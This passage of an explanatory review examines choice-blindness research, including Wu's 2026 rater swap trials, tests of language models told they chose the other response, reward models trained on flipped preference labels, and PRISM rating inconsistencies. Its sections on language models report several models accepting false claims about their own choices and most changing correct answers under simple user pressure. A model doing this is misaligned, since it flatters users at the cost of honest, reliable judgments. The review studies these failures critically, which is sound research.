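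Ten people never objected during the experiment, but afterwards they identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had thought the mismatches were part of the experiment. One had reacted to the wrong picture with "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for choosing it. People who had reported only some swaps mostly said they had kept quiet about the rest because they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

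The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, like those in the Lund studies, and the results were much less clear. The 23 participants reported 60% of 184 swaps but marked only 43% of them on the sheet. They marked 29% of the swaps they had not reported and 9% of the ordinary pairs.

The 29% probably understates how many of these swaps people had noticed, because they also forgot many of the swaps they had reported, marking only 53% of those. Suppose people are equally likely to remember a swap they noticed silently, and that they mark unnoticed swaps as often as ordinary pairs. If s is the share of silent swaps that they noticed, then

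0.53s + 0.09(1 − s) = 0.29

which makes s about 45%. The same calculation for the colour photographs gives about 96%. So nearly all the silence in the first experiment came from people who had noticed the swap, but only about half of it did in the second.

Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people noticed 65.5% of all unreported swaps. This average covers different rates for the photographs and the faces, and the faces are more relevant to the original studies. The researchers' claim that their results suggest "no failure of detection" is too strong, because participants neither reported nor later identified 26% of the face swaps.

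The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the memory test. Someone who missed a swap could look at the sheet, remember explaining the picture on the left, see that they prefer the one on the right, and work out that the computer swapped them. People's comments from before they learned about the trick are better evidence. When the researchers asked if anything about the first experiment had seemed special, 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed selections.

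### What a wider pupil can show

The researchers also measured pupil size during the five seconds before participants explained their choices. Pupils widen with surprise, arousal and mental effort. The researchers matched the brightness of the pictures so that light would not affect the results. Pupils were wider on swap trials than on ordinary ones in both experiments, whether or not people reported the swap. Grassi and colleagues take this as evidence that participants who didn't report the swap had still noticed it.

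Pupils responded differently to the swapped pictures, but that doesn't show that people knew anyone had replaced their choice. A person might be surprised by a picture without knowing why, or might work harder to find something nice to say about it. On every swap trial, people also saw a picture they had rejected, which could affect their pupils even if they had forgotten which one they chose. Neither experiment included trials in which people knowingly looked at the rejected picture, so the researchers can't separate these possibilities.

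The researchers' own prediction about swaps that people neither reported nor remembered also failed in the second experiment. They expected pupils to respond as they did on ordinary trials, but pupils widened about as much as they did for reported swaps. People may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, or they may never have been aware of a mismatch even though their pupils responded. For the colour photographs, the estimated response to such swaps was smaller and could have been zero, but the estimate came from only 16 trials.

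An earlier pupil study at Lund had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Observing and influencing preferences in real time*, Pärnamets (2015) describes an experiment in which 76 people chose between faces and detected 59% of the swaps. Their pupils were wider when they detected a swap than when they didn't. If everyone had noticed the swaps and some had kept quiet, one would expect similar surprise in both cases, so Pärnamets takes the difference as evidence that silent participants had missed the swap.

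A mixture would explain this result equally well. If half of the silent participants had noticed the swap and half hadn't, their average response would fall between those of people who reported a swap and people who saw no swap. Grassi and colleagues say a later write-up of the Lund study found this pattern. Their own data showed no difference between reported and unreported swaps, but they had fewer participants and acknowledge that some of their comparisons were too small to be reliable.

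### When the experimenter seems incompetent

The people who blamed a wrong key press had noticed a mismatch and decided it was their own fault. Whether someone reaches that conclusion should depend on how likely they think an experimenter error is. Marchant and colleagues tested this by making the experimenter look more or less reliable.

In their first experiment, 77 students chose between 15 pairs of faces on a computer and then clicked a button to give a reason, such as "Eyes" or "Nose". One button was labelled "I chose the other card". The computer swapped the faces on trials 7, 10 and 14. Between trials 8 and 9, a fake Windows error interrupted the task for two of the three groups, and an actor posing as a researcher came to fix it. He acted confidently with one group and told the other that he didn't really have the skills for this kind of problem.

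In the second experiment, with 41 students, the same actor posed as another participant in the waiting room and praised or disparaged the laboratory. The table shows how many people reported each swap:

| | Trial 7 | Trial 10 | Trial 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no error message | 13% | 13% | 29% |
| First experiment, competent (error after trial 8) | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| First experiment, incompetent (error after trial 8) | 11% | 44% | 30% |
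| Second experiment, competent | 0% | 10% | 14% |
| Second experiment, incompetent | 25% | 20% | 15% |

Each time, the effect was largest on the first swap after the actor's performance and then faded. The groups were small, and the 25% in the second experiment was five people. The third experiment had 442 online participants and varied only the welcome message, which described the research team as more or less experienced. People told that the team was less experienced reported more swaps on trial 7, but not on later trials. That difference was statistically significant only because Marchant and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

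To explain the results, Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a noisy error signal, and that people report the swap only if the signal passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how likely people think an error is and how serious the downsides of reporting one seem.

For example, suppose a participant has a vague feeling that this isn't the face they picked, and that such a feeling is five times as likely after a real swap as after an ordinary trial. If the participant thinks the computer shows the wrong face once in 100 trials, the odds of a swap are 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. For a participant who thinks it does so once in four trials, the odds are 5 to 3, or about 63%. So the same feeling would lead the first to doubt their memory and the second to doubt the computer.

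A lower threshold should also produce more false alarms, or reports of a swap that didn't happen. In the second experiment, false alarms rose from 0.4% of ordinary trials in the competent group to 2.9% in the incompetent group. In the third, they rose from 2.4% to 3.9%. People who doubted the experimenter were therefore probably more willing to say that something was wrong, rather than better at seeing swaps.

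Marchant and colleagues think the cues mainly changed how likely people thought errors were, though they can't rule out that the cues also made complaining feel less awkward. In the first experiment, the group with the competent researcher reported as many swaps on trial 10 as the group without an error message. This suggests that participants trust the experimenter unless they have a reason not to.

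### What each explanation predicts

There are three main explanations for a participant's silence. They may not have registered the mismatch at all, they may have registered it without becoming aware of it, or they may have been aware of it and said nothing. In the last case, they may have kept quiet out of politeness, or because they trusted the experimenter and blamed themselves. These explanations make different predictions:

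| | Payment for reporting swaps, offered afterwards | Anonymity | Later preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not registered | No more reports than guessing would produce | No effect | May move towards the false choice |
| Registered without awareness | No confident reports, though guesses may beat chance | No effect | May move towards the false choice |
| Aware, but polite | Many more reports | More reports | No change |
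| Aware, but blamed themselves | More reports, once people learn that swaps happened | Little effect | May move towards the false choice |

The timing of the payment matters because a reward announced in advance would also make people look harder. None of the experiments described here paid people for reporting swaps. Grassi and colleagues did offer half of their first group a better chance in a raffle for €50 vouchers, but the reward was for picking the higher-rated photographs. The offer had no clear effect on how many swaps people reported, although the estimate was very imprecise and both halves said they were highly motivated.

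Researchers can partly test whether people miss the switch or only keep quiet about it by telling them about the swaps and asking them to look out for them. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) describes an online experiment by the Lund group in which 200 people each saw eight swapped faces. Half of the participants knew that swaps would happen and were told to detect them. They still missed 24%, compared with 58% in the group that didn't know.

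This is the Lund group's best evidence that some people really do miss swaps, although Vogel's thesis predates the Tübingen paper and so doesn't address it. People who have been asked to report swaps have no polite reason to keep quiet. The instruction also makes them look harder, so uninformed people should miss at least as many. Careless clicking could account for some of the 24%. So could the wording of the detection button, "I actually preferred the other face", because someone who noticed the swap but now liked the new face might not press it.

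The 24% is close to what the Tübingen memory test implies. If people noticed about half of the face swaps they let pass, they missed roughly 20% of all swaps. The two experiments differ in too many ways for the agreement to mean much, but both suggest that people miss a substantial minority of swapped faces and notice many others without saying so.

Warning people about swaps doesn't always help them notice one. Marchant and colleagues cite a study of eyewitnesses by Sagana and others in which a warning that errors might occur did not clearly increase detection, though it may have made detection faster.

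Politeness alone seems a weak explanation. The uninformed participants in the Lund experiment were online, with no experimenter to offend, and still let 58% of the swaps pass. People let about 40% pass in the Tübingen experiments, the first of which had an experimenter in the room throughout. Vogel also lists several studies that found no link between missing swaps and questionnaire measures of social desirability, the wish to make a good impression. Grassi and colleagues describe this evidence as mixed. These questionnaires also would not identify people who kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

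People's later preferences also suggest that they weren't just being polite. In the Lund experiment, people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again, even if they had been looking out for swaps. Students who accepted false political answers still leaned towards them a week later. Someone who silently disagreed with the experimenter would have no reason to shift their preferences in this way.

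Grassi and colleagues suggest that such people changed their minds and later forgot some of what had happened. Several of their participants said the two photographs were about equally good, and one called the choice "a 50:50 decision". People with no strong view may knowingly accept the other photograph and then prefer it. If so, their introspection worked, but their first choice was weak evidence of a lasting preference.

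The hardest possibility to test is that people register a mismatch without becoming aware of it. The lower confidence that Argentine participants reported in altered answers could reflect this, but it could also reflect conscious doubt. Vogel scanned the brains of 57 people as they chose between faces. Activity in areas associated with monitoring outcomes and with reasoning rose when people detected a swap, but not when they missed one. But in a separate analysis of the period when people silently explained their choices, missed swaps produced more activity than ordinary trials in areas associated with checking whether a memory is real. Vogel suggests that this may reflect a conflict between a true memory and a false belief. The scans can't show whether people were aware of any such conflict.

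All of these figures depend on how researchers count detections. Grassi and colleagues counted a swap as reported if the participant's explanation clearly referred to the original picture, even if the participant did not object. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, found that people detected at most 37.2% of swapped financial choices. When people did not detect the swap, 62% of their responses kept to their initial preferences and only 20% implied a significant change. Some of that 62% might have counted as detections under the rule Grassi and colleagues used.

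### Trusting an assistant's summary

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, so applying their results to one is inference. If people keep quiet because they trust whoever hands back their answer, they may also accept a trusted system's summary of what they want. The saved preference would be wrong whether they missed the error or blamed themselves for it, but the developer would need a different remedy for each.

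Suppose the email assistant wrongly tells its user, "You prefer long, warm emails." If the user hasn't noticed the error, making the statement more prominent or showing an example of such an email may help. But a user who trusts the assistant and notices the mismatch may think, "I must have clicked the wrong one." A false record of the click would give them more reason to doubt their memory, as a convincing card trick does for participants in an experiment. This user needs to know that the assistant's notes are sometimes wrong and easy to correct. Both users might do better if the assistant showed them the two drafts again without saying which one it had recorded.

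Trust may also grow with use. In the Lund experiment, uninformed participants were less likely to detect the first swap when it followed a longer run of accurate feedback.

Warning users that the assistant makes mistakes could lead them to change accurate preferences. In Marchant and colleagues' second experiment, people reported 8% of swaps overall when they thought the laboratory was competent and 20% when they didn't. If the experiment's rates of correct and false reports applied to 1,000 saved preferences, 50 of them wrong, users who trust the assistant would correct four errors and wrongly change about four accurate preferences. Users who expect mistakes would correct ten errors but wrongly change about 28 accurate preferences, leaving about 68 wrong instead of 50. The rates come from 41 students judging faces, and a real user's "wrong" change might reflect a new preference. Even so,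 a developer who adds such a warning should check whether the corrections are accurate as well as count them.

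## Raters and language models handed back the wrong AI response

Wu (2026), of the Cambridge Judge Business School, ran swap trials on the kind of comparison that chatbot raters make every day. The preprint, *Aligning to Illusions*, also tests whether a language model notices when someone misstates a choice the model made, and how reversing some training labels affects a reward model. Wu concludes that the method of asking shapes the preferences used in RLHF, and that neither raters, AI judges nor standard tests can detect this. The experiments support some parts of that conclusion much better than others.

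### Fifty raters and 200 swaps

The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of people's choices between responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person read 20 short conversations, each with two possible AI responses side by side, and picked the better response. After ten of the choices, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. Four of those ten pages showed the response the person had rejected.

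The page didn't show the other response or label this one as A or B, so people could catch a swap only by remembering what they had read. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), a little less often than people had objected immediately in the first face experiment (13%).

All 18 objections came from 11 people, and the other 39 did not object to any of their four swaps. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% for the non-detection rate, calculated as if the 200 trials were independent. Because people who caught one swap tended to catch others, the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

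A swap counted as detected only if the person said explicitly that this wasn't the response they had picked. People who only criticised the response counted as having missed the swap. Two language models applied the rule and agreed on every case, which is plausible for such a simple task. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had never objected described the swaps, so the 91% counted as missed includes some swaps that people noticed but didn't mention.

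### Where the reasons came from

Wu also had language models sort the 200 written reasons by the response they seemed to draw on, without telling them which reasons counted as detections:

| What the reason drew on | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person said the response was the wrong one | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response they had chosen | 69 | Praise for further details about Columbus, which only the chosen response contained |
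| The response on the page | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps", when only the swapped response had steps |
| Neither in particular | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

In one case, a user had asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose a response explaining that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning and that people may have extended the association to Lucifer. The next page instead showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant clearly confabulated, praising this worse response for its "specific and accurate information" and repeating the claim about the brightest object.

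But only 42 of the reasons (21%) show this kind of adoption. In 111 undetected swaps, the reason could be traced to one response, and in 69 of these (62%) it was the response the person had really chosen. These people may have started writing from memory without reading the page closely. Their original choice seems to have rested on something they could still recall, which is evidence in favour of the label.

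The sorting of reasons is less certain than the detection count, because two responses to the same question often share content and the source of a reason can be ambiguous. Four language models first sorted the reasons, and a person checked their results. Three other models then reviewed the reasons attributed to the swapped response and moved 13 of them elsewhere, which suggests that the first round had put about 55 in that group, about a quarter of them wrongly. Wu acknowledges that human checks of a sample would help.

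### Language models told they chose the other response

Developers can also use a language model instead of a human rater to compare responses, so Wu tested 15 models from eight companies on 200 pairs from the same dataset. Each model chose a response and explained why. Wu then sent a message that misstated the choice, for example "Great, so you preferred Response A" when the model had picked B, and asked what made A stronger. The model's first answer was still in the conversation.

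In an earlier trial run, DeepSeek-V3 caught the error in 99 of 100 cases, but in one exchange it accepted the wrong response as its own choice. It had first chosen B, calling A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it agreed, praised A for being focused and clear, and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent.

In the main experiment, nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. GPT-4o-mini decided whether each reply counted as acceptance, and when Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the job, the two disagreed on about 4% of cases. So a model at 4.1% may be no worse than one at 1.5%, but a model at 33% is clearly worse.

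Wu then repeated the test with models that had given only a choice, such as "B", without reasons. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every error, and acceptance fell in one model. The abstract's statement that blindness surged "to over 50%" describes the most extreme case.

Wu concludes that models that missed the swap once their reasons were removed had been comparing the false statement with their earlier text, not monitoring themselves. But that text is the model's record of what it chose, so checking it is the right thing to do. Even without the reasons, the text still showed that the model had chosen B. A model that then explains why it preferred A has either not checked the text or gone along with the user. The user's message asked it to explain the strengths of A, and a model trained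 to do what users ask may have just done so. Going along would be harder if the model's own arguments for B were still in the text.

The models were more likely to accept the false statement when their first preference was "weak", which Wu defined as disagreeing with the human label in the dataset. This doesn't measure how sure the model was, so the result doesn't show that models, like people, notice swaps more often when they have strong opinions. The definition also creates a bias, because in these cases the models were told they had chosen the response that a human preferred. A model might have accepted the correction because, on a second look, that response was better.

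In a separate test, the message described the model's choice correctly but added pressure: "I think Response A is much better. I think you should reconsider." The median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 models because a coding error had mixed the pressure with a false statement for the other two. Even a neutral request to reconsider can lead a model to change its answer. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models asked to rethink an answer frequently change it, that the second answer is often worse, and that the wording of the request affects how often they change.

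The 91.4% matters more for a person discussing a comparison with a chatbot than for the automatic labelling of training data, where the judge usually sees a prompt and two responses and nobody argues with its verdict. Wu's claim that AI judges offer "no remedy" for the failings of human raters is stronger than these results support. The nine models that rejected nearly every false statement did better than the human participants did on the closest equivalent task, although the models, unlike the participants, could reread their choice.

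### Models that defend an earlier answer

Language models can also stick with their first answer too often. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

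The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the advice disagreed with that answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although it gave the model no new information about the city. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model.

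*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that six openly available models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers presented as the user's. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, a study of 19 models, reports that they may favour their first choice when evaluating options.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that models give too much weight to disagreement. If a model is 80% sure of B and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A, the model's confidence in B should fall to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as this calculation requires. In this example, a drop of that size would leave it 37% sure of B, so it would switch to A. Agreement had almost exactly the effect it should have.

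One part of this study is closer to a swap trial than Wu's test. The researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, then rewrote the conversation to make it appear that the model had answered wrongly. The model abandoned this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. In about a quarter of cases, it stood by an obvious error it had never made. In Wu's test, the true record stayed in the conversation and only the user's description was false, which may be one reason most models noticed the mismatch.

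A developer who asks an AI judge to check its own verdict should hide the first verdict, because the judge may otherwise confirm it just because it appears to be its own. If the verdict has to be visible, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* suggests presenting it as the user's, which reduced overconfidence in its tests.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

In the last experiment, Wu trained reward models on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF after reversing the labels of a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. The models were small by current standards. DeBERTa-v3-base has 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and Gemma-2-2B has about 2 billion. Wu tested them on 8,552 other pairs with the original labels.

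The preference signal here is the average margin by which the reward model scores the response people preferred above the other one. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved this margin for DeBERTa, and flipping about 33% halved it for Gemma. But accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, hardly changed until the flip rate was high.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. If 70% of people prefer response A and errors reverse a share ε of the labels at random, the recorded share for A is 0.7(1 − ε) + 0.3ε. Its lead over 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, but A stays ahead until ε reaches one half. In this table, the second and third columns are calculated for that example, and the last two are Wu's measurements for DeBERTa:

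| Labels flipped | Recorded votes for A | Gap a reward model should learn | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs where the model reversed its preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | – | – |
| 10% | 66% | 0.66 | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 58% | 0.32 | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher, so accuracy can stay high even when the gap between the scores shrinks a lot. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) had already found this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, using four datasets and four models. With 30% of labels flipped, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The predicted probabilities moved towards 50% without reversing.

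Other researchers report similar results. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted 25% of the labels at random, accuracy on a standard test fell only from 84.3% to 80.4%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated noisy raters who gave the "wrong" label for 33.6% of 300,000 pairs. Larger reward models still improved in much the same way, though the paper suggests they need more data to average out the noise. When 50% of the labels are wrong, the right and wrong labels cancel out, and *PaTaRM* (2025) found that a Bradley-Terry reward model then does no better than chance.

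Under the formula, a reward model that learned the recorded shares exactly would lose half of its margin by the time 25% of labels were flipped, and sooner for pairs with a clear winner. DeBERTa's 16% fits this, but Gemma's 33% is too high. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust. The 33% estimate also comes from a curve fitted to only five flip rates, so its exact value is uncertain.

A halved margin isn't necessarily harmful. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, the ranking of responses would stay the same, and a developer could restore the margin by doubling the scores. Reversals measure the damage better. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa's preference reversed on 11.3% of test pairs while its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Two models trained on the same clean labels would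 probably also disagree on some pairs, so the flipped labels probably don't account for every reversal. Still, a developer who looked only at accuracy wouldn't see how many preferences had reversed.

As the labels became less informative, the models relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. Wu also reports 0.39 with 50% flipped, but that figure uses a different correlation measure, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.16.

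To see whether weaker reward models choose worse responses, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and scored these selections with the model trained on clean labels. The clean model's selections scored 0.335 higher than a random response. With 50% of the training labels flipped, the improvement was effectively zero.

Wu warns that the corrupted models' scores still rose as the models chose from more responses, which gave an "illusion of optimization". But the highest of 64 scores will normally be higher than the highest of two, even if the scores are random numbers, so the rise is not a special effect of flipped labels. The warning is still useful for anyone who treats a reward model's own score as evidence of progress. The test also judged quality with a reward model that matched human labels only about two-thirds of the time.

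In one respect, the experiment makes the problem easier to see than it would be in practice, because Wu had clean test labels and a clean model for comparison. A developer's test labels usually come from the same raters as the training labels and contain the same kinds of error. A measured accuracy of 63% could mean that the raters disagree about taste, that many of them clicked carelessly, or that the software saved some answers the wrong way round.

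### Flips on close pairs

Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. One version of the experiment flipped every label in the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, where one response was clearly better, and the other flipped every label in the 30% with the smallest margins. Flipping the clear pairs left most of the signal intact, and DeBERTa reversed its preference on 23% of test pairs, not much more than when the same number of labels were flipped at random. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and DeBERTa reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random.

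Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. During training, each pair changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the response the rater rejected. If the two scores are equal, that probability is 50%. If the chosen response is already three points ahead, it is about 5%, so the pair changes the scores much less. Close pairs therefore keep changing the model after it has learned the obvious ones.

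This can't be the whole explanation. When a pair has a three-point gap, the model gives a 95% probability to the higher-scoring response. Flipping the label rejects that response, so training on the pair pushes the model hard in the wrong direction. By the same formula, flipping clear pairs ought to do more harm than flipping close ones. Wu doesn't say how the experiment measured the margins used to rank the pairs, which makes the result hard to interpret.

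There is also evidence that flipping labels can help. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on the original human labels, then flipped the labels of pairs in which that model preferred the rejected response, which made up 25% of HH-RLHF. Training a chatbot on the flipped labels gave better results overall. If Wu's smallest margins included negative ones, many of the "close" pairs would have been the kind whose flipping improved results in *RLTHF*. If the close pairs were simply those with nearly equal scores, the two studies changed different labels and don't necessarily conflict.

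The test is also much harsher than anything uncertain raters would produce. Suppose 55% of people prefer A in a close pair. If raters clicked at random, the recorded share preferring A would fall to 50%, and the model would learn nothing from the pair. Reversing every label lowers it to 45%, which teaches the model the opposite of what most people prefer. When *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulated mistakes by people judging which of two preferences is stronger, it made mistakes more likely when the two were close in strength, but never more likely than a correct answer. It describes this as more realistic than spreading errors evenly.

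Developers can correct for random flips in preference labels if they know how common they are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that gives extra weight to the recorded label and subtracts part of the penalty for the opposite one. If 30% of labels are wrong, the weights are 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and the errors cancel out on average. But the method assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. If raters consistently favour longer answers, or the wording of the question makes all of them think of tone instead of accuracy, no single flip rate describes the errors, and collecting more data from the same raters won't remove them.

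### From a missed swap to a wrong label

The three experiments seem to form one argument, in which raters don't notice swapped answers, AI judges aren't reliably better, and reward models trained on swapped labels go wrong without obvious signs. The weakest step is from the raters to the reward models, because companies don't swap their raters' answers.

In Wu's experiment, as in ordinary annotation, people made their choice before anyone asked them to explain it. A developer who bought the data from these 50 people would receive their 1,000 original choices, unchanged by the swap. The participant who defended the claim that Lucifer is a planet would still have contributed a label in favour of the response about Venus, and missing the swap is poor evidence that this label was wrong.

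Wu argues that it doesn't matter for training whether people missed a swap or noticed it and said nothing, because either way they "produce the same corrupted training signal". This would be true if the software saved the response on the justification page as the person's choice. Otherwise the signal isn't corrupted, and the difference matters a lot, because someone who remembers their choice well enough to notice a swap is more likely to have had a reason for that choice.

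Participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wu mentions this figure only briefly, but it is the most relevant one for label quality. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the dataset's raters about 63% of the time. Wu estimates from the 63% that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong, but this is probably too low. If researchers and raters made independent mistakes at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply that each was wrong about 25% of the time. For only 10% to 15% of the raters' labels to be wrong, the researchers would have had to be wrong about a third of the time.

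Even that calculation assumes that one response is better, so any disagreement means somebody made a mistake. Two people can also disagree because they want different things. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also treats disagreement as error. It holds that people's judgments follow a stable preference, described by the Bradley-Terry model, and that wrong labels come from outside, through distraction or deliberate tampering, more often for some pairs than for others. Wu, by contrast, holds that raters construct many of their preferences on the spot. The swap trials can't show which view is right, for the same reason the jam experiment couldn't. Giving the same person the same pair again would be a better test.

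The rater study is also small, and no other group has repeated it. Its participants were crowd workers, and professional raters may read more carefully. Wu points out that professional platforms often keep both responses on the screen, which would make a swap easier to notice, and that most raters don't have to write a justification. The 91% figure could therefore be too high or too low for a real annotation project.

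The results matter more for projects that ask raters for reasons. If the software shows the wrong response, some raters may give reasons for a response they didn't choose. The results also matter for companies that check their data by asking raters to confirm their saved answers, since people in this experiment objected to fewer than one error in ten.

Wu describes such a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ratings for AI responses. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by looking through the data by hand, months after the release. If a similar bug affected human choices, asking raters to confirm their recorded choices would probably miss most of the errors. As with the email drafts, showing raters each pair again with neither response marked would be better.

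## The same rater giving different scores to the same material

In some existing datasets, people rated the same material twice, so researchers can compare their two scores without deceiving anyone. If a rater gives a chatbot reply 10 points out of 100 and later gives the same reply 100, at least one score is a poor record of what that person thinks. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in two datasets and tried to explain why the scores differed.

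One possible reason is that the rater had no opinion. The idea of a non-attitude goes back to Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which used a survey that asked the same people the same questions at different times. On several political issues, their earlier and later answers were only weakly correlated. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the answers as essentially random, which suggests that many respondents had no stable attitude. People without an opinion may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Later research found that survey results change greatly when people can say "I don't know".

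A weak correlation between two rounds of answers has more than one explanation, though. Suppose 30 of every 100 people hold firm views on a yes-or-no question, split evenly, and the other 70 answer at random each time. All 30 repeat their answer, and so do about 35 of the 70, so 65% of answers match and the correlation is 0.3. About 65% would also match if everyone had a mild leaning, half towards yes and half towards no, and 77% of the time gave the answer they leaned towards. Asking twice therefore measures how unstable the answers are but can't identify which people lack an opinion.

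### Sorting the answers

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four kinds and suggest a different treatment for each:

| Kind of answer | What points to it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Very different scores for the same item, where the content gives no basis for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Different scores when only the wording changes | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
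| Measurement artifact, such as a misread task | Scores that make no sense for the content, or that depend on the order of items | Fix the procedure or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Similar scores across repeats and rewordings | Train on it |

For ratings on a 100-point scale, they suggest treating two scores within about 15 points of each other as consistent. Most widely used preference datasets don't allow these tests, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. They could run only one test on each of the two datasets they chose, a repeat test on one and a rewording test on the other.

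### Repeated chatbot replies

For the first dataset, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so that one score wouldn't influence the next.

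Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored nearly identical material. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by 15 points or more. If people had placed the slider at random, about 72% of the pairs would have differed by at least that much.

But only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same reply as well as the same prompt, and only 44 of those came from the same model. In the other pairs, the participant may have had a good reason to score the replies differently. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many of the 683 pairs were exact repeats, so we don't know how often people contradicted themselves on identical material.

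They also report that the typical participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs and that scores differed by 23.7 points on average. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 20% inconsistency rate. Even if the 547 consistent pairs all differed by just under 15 points, the other 136 would have to differ by nearly 60 on average, yet the 44 exact repeats differed by 35 on average.

The higher figures probably come from a larger count in an appendix, where 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. That count may include pairs of replies from different models to the same message. Each PRISM conversation opened with up to four replies, which gives up to six pairs per conversation and about 48,000 across the dataset. People are supposed to score different replies differently, so the 56% is not good evidence that people contradict themselves.

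Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the 44 exact repeats by reading them:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 by one person |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
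| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

These are shares of cases selected because the scores differed, so they don't mean that 57% of ratings are non-attitudes. The 25 cases are less than 4% of the 683 pairs. The selection would also have missed some people without an opinion, since two random slider positions fall within 15 points of each other 28% of the time.

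Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but none of the cases involving opinions or values. They take this as evidence that their categories capture a real distinction. But they used the type of content to assign the categories, reasoning that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, so the pattern mostly reflects their own rule.

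The "Hello" scores have another possible explanation. In PRISM, the model with the highest-scored opening reply continued the conversation, so participants could use the slider to vote for a model. A participant might then give the same greeting 100 beside worse replies and 10 beside better ones. In that case, the person had a preference, but the score also depended on the other replies.

Some of the repeated ratings may have been made at the same time. After the opening message, participants rated two replies from the same model at each turn, and the two could be identical. During a discussion of slavery, one participant gave 90 and 59 to the same reply to "Do you want to change the topic?" That exact exchange is unlikely to have happened twice. If the two replies were side by side, the scores suggest careless use of the slider more than a change of opinion over time. Kirk and colleagues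 acknowledge that the scale adds some noise to each person's ratings.

### Reworded requests

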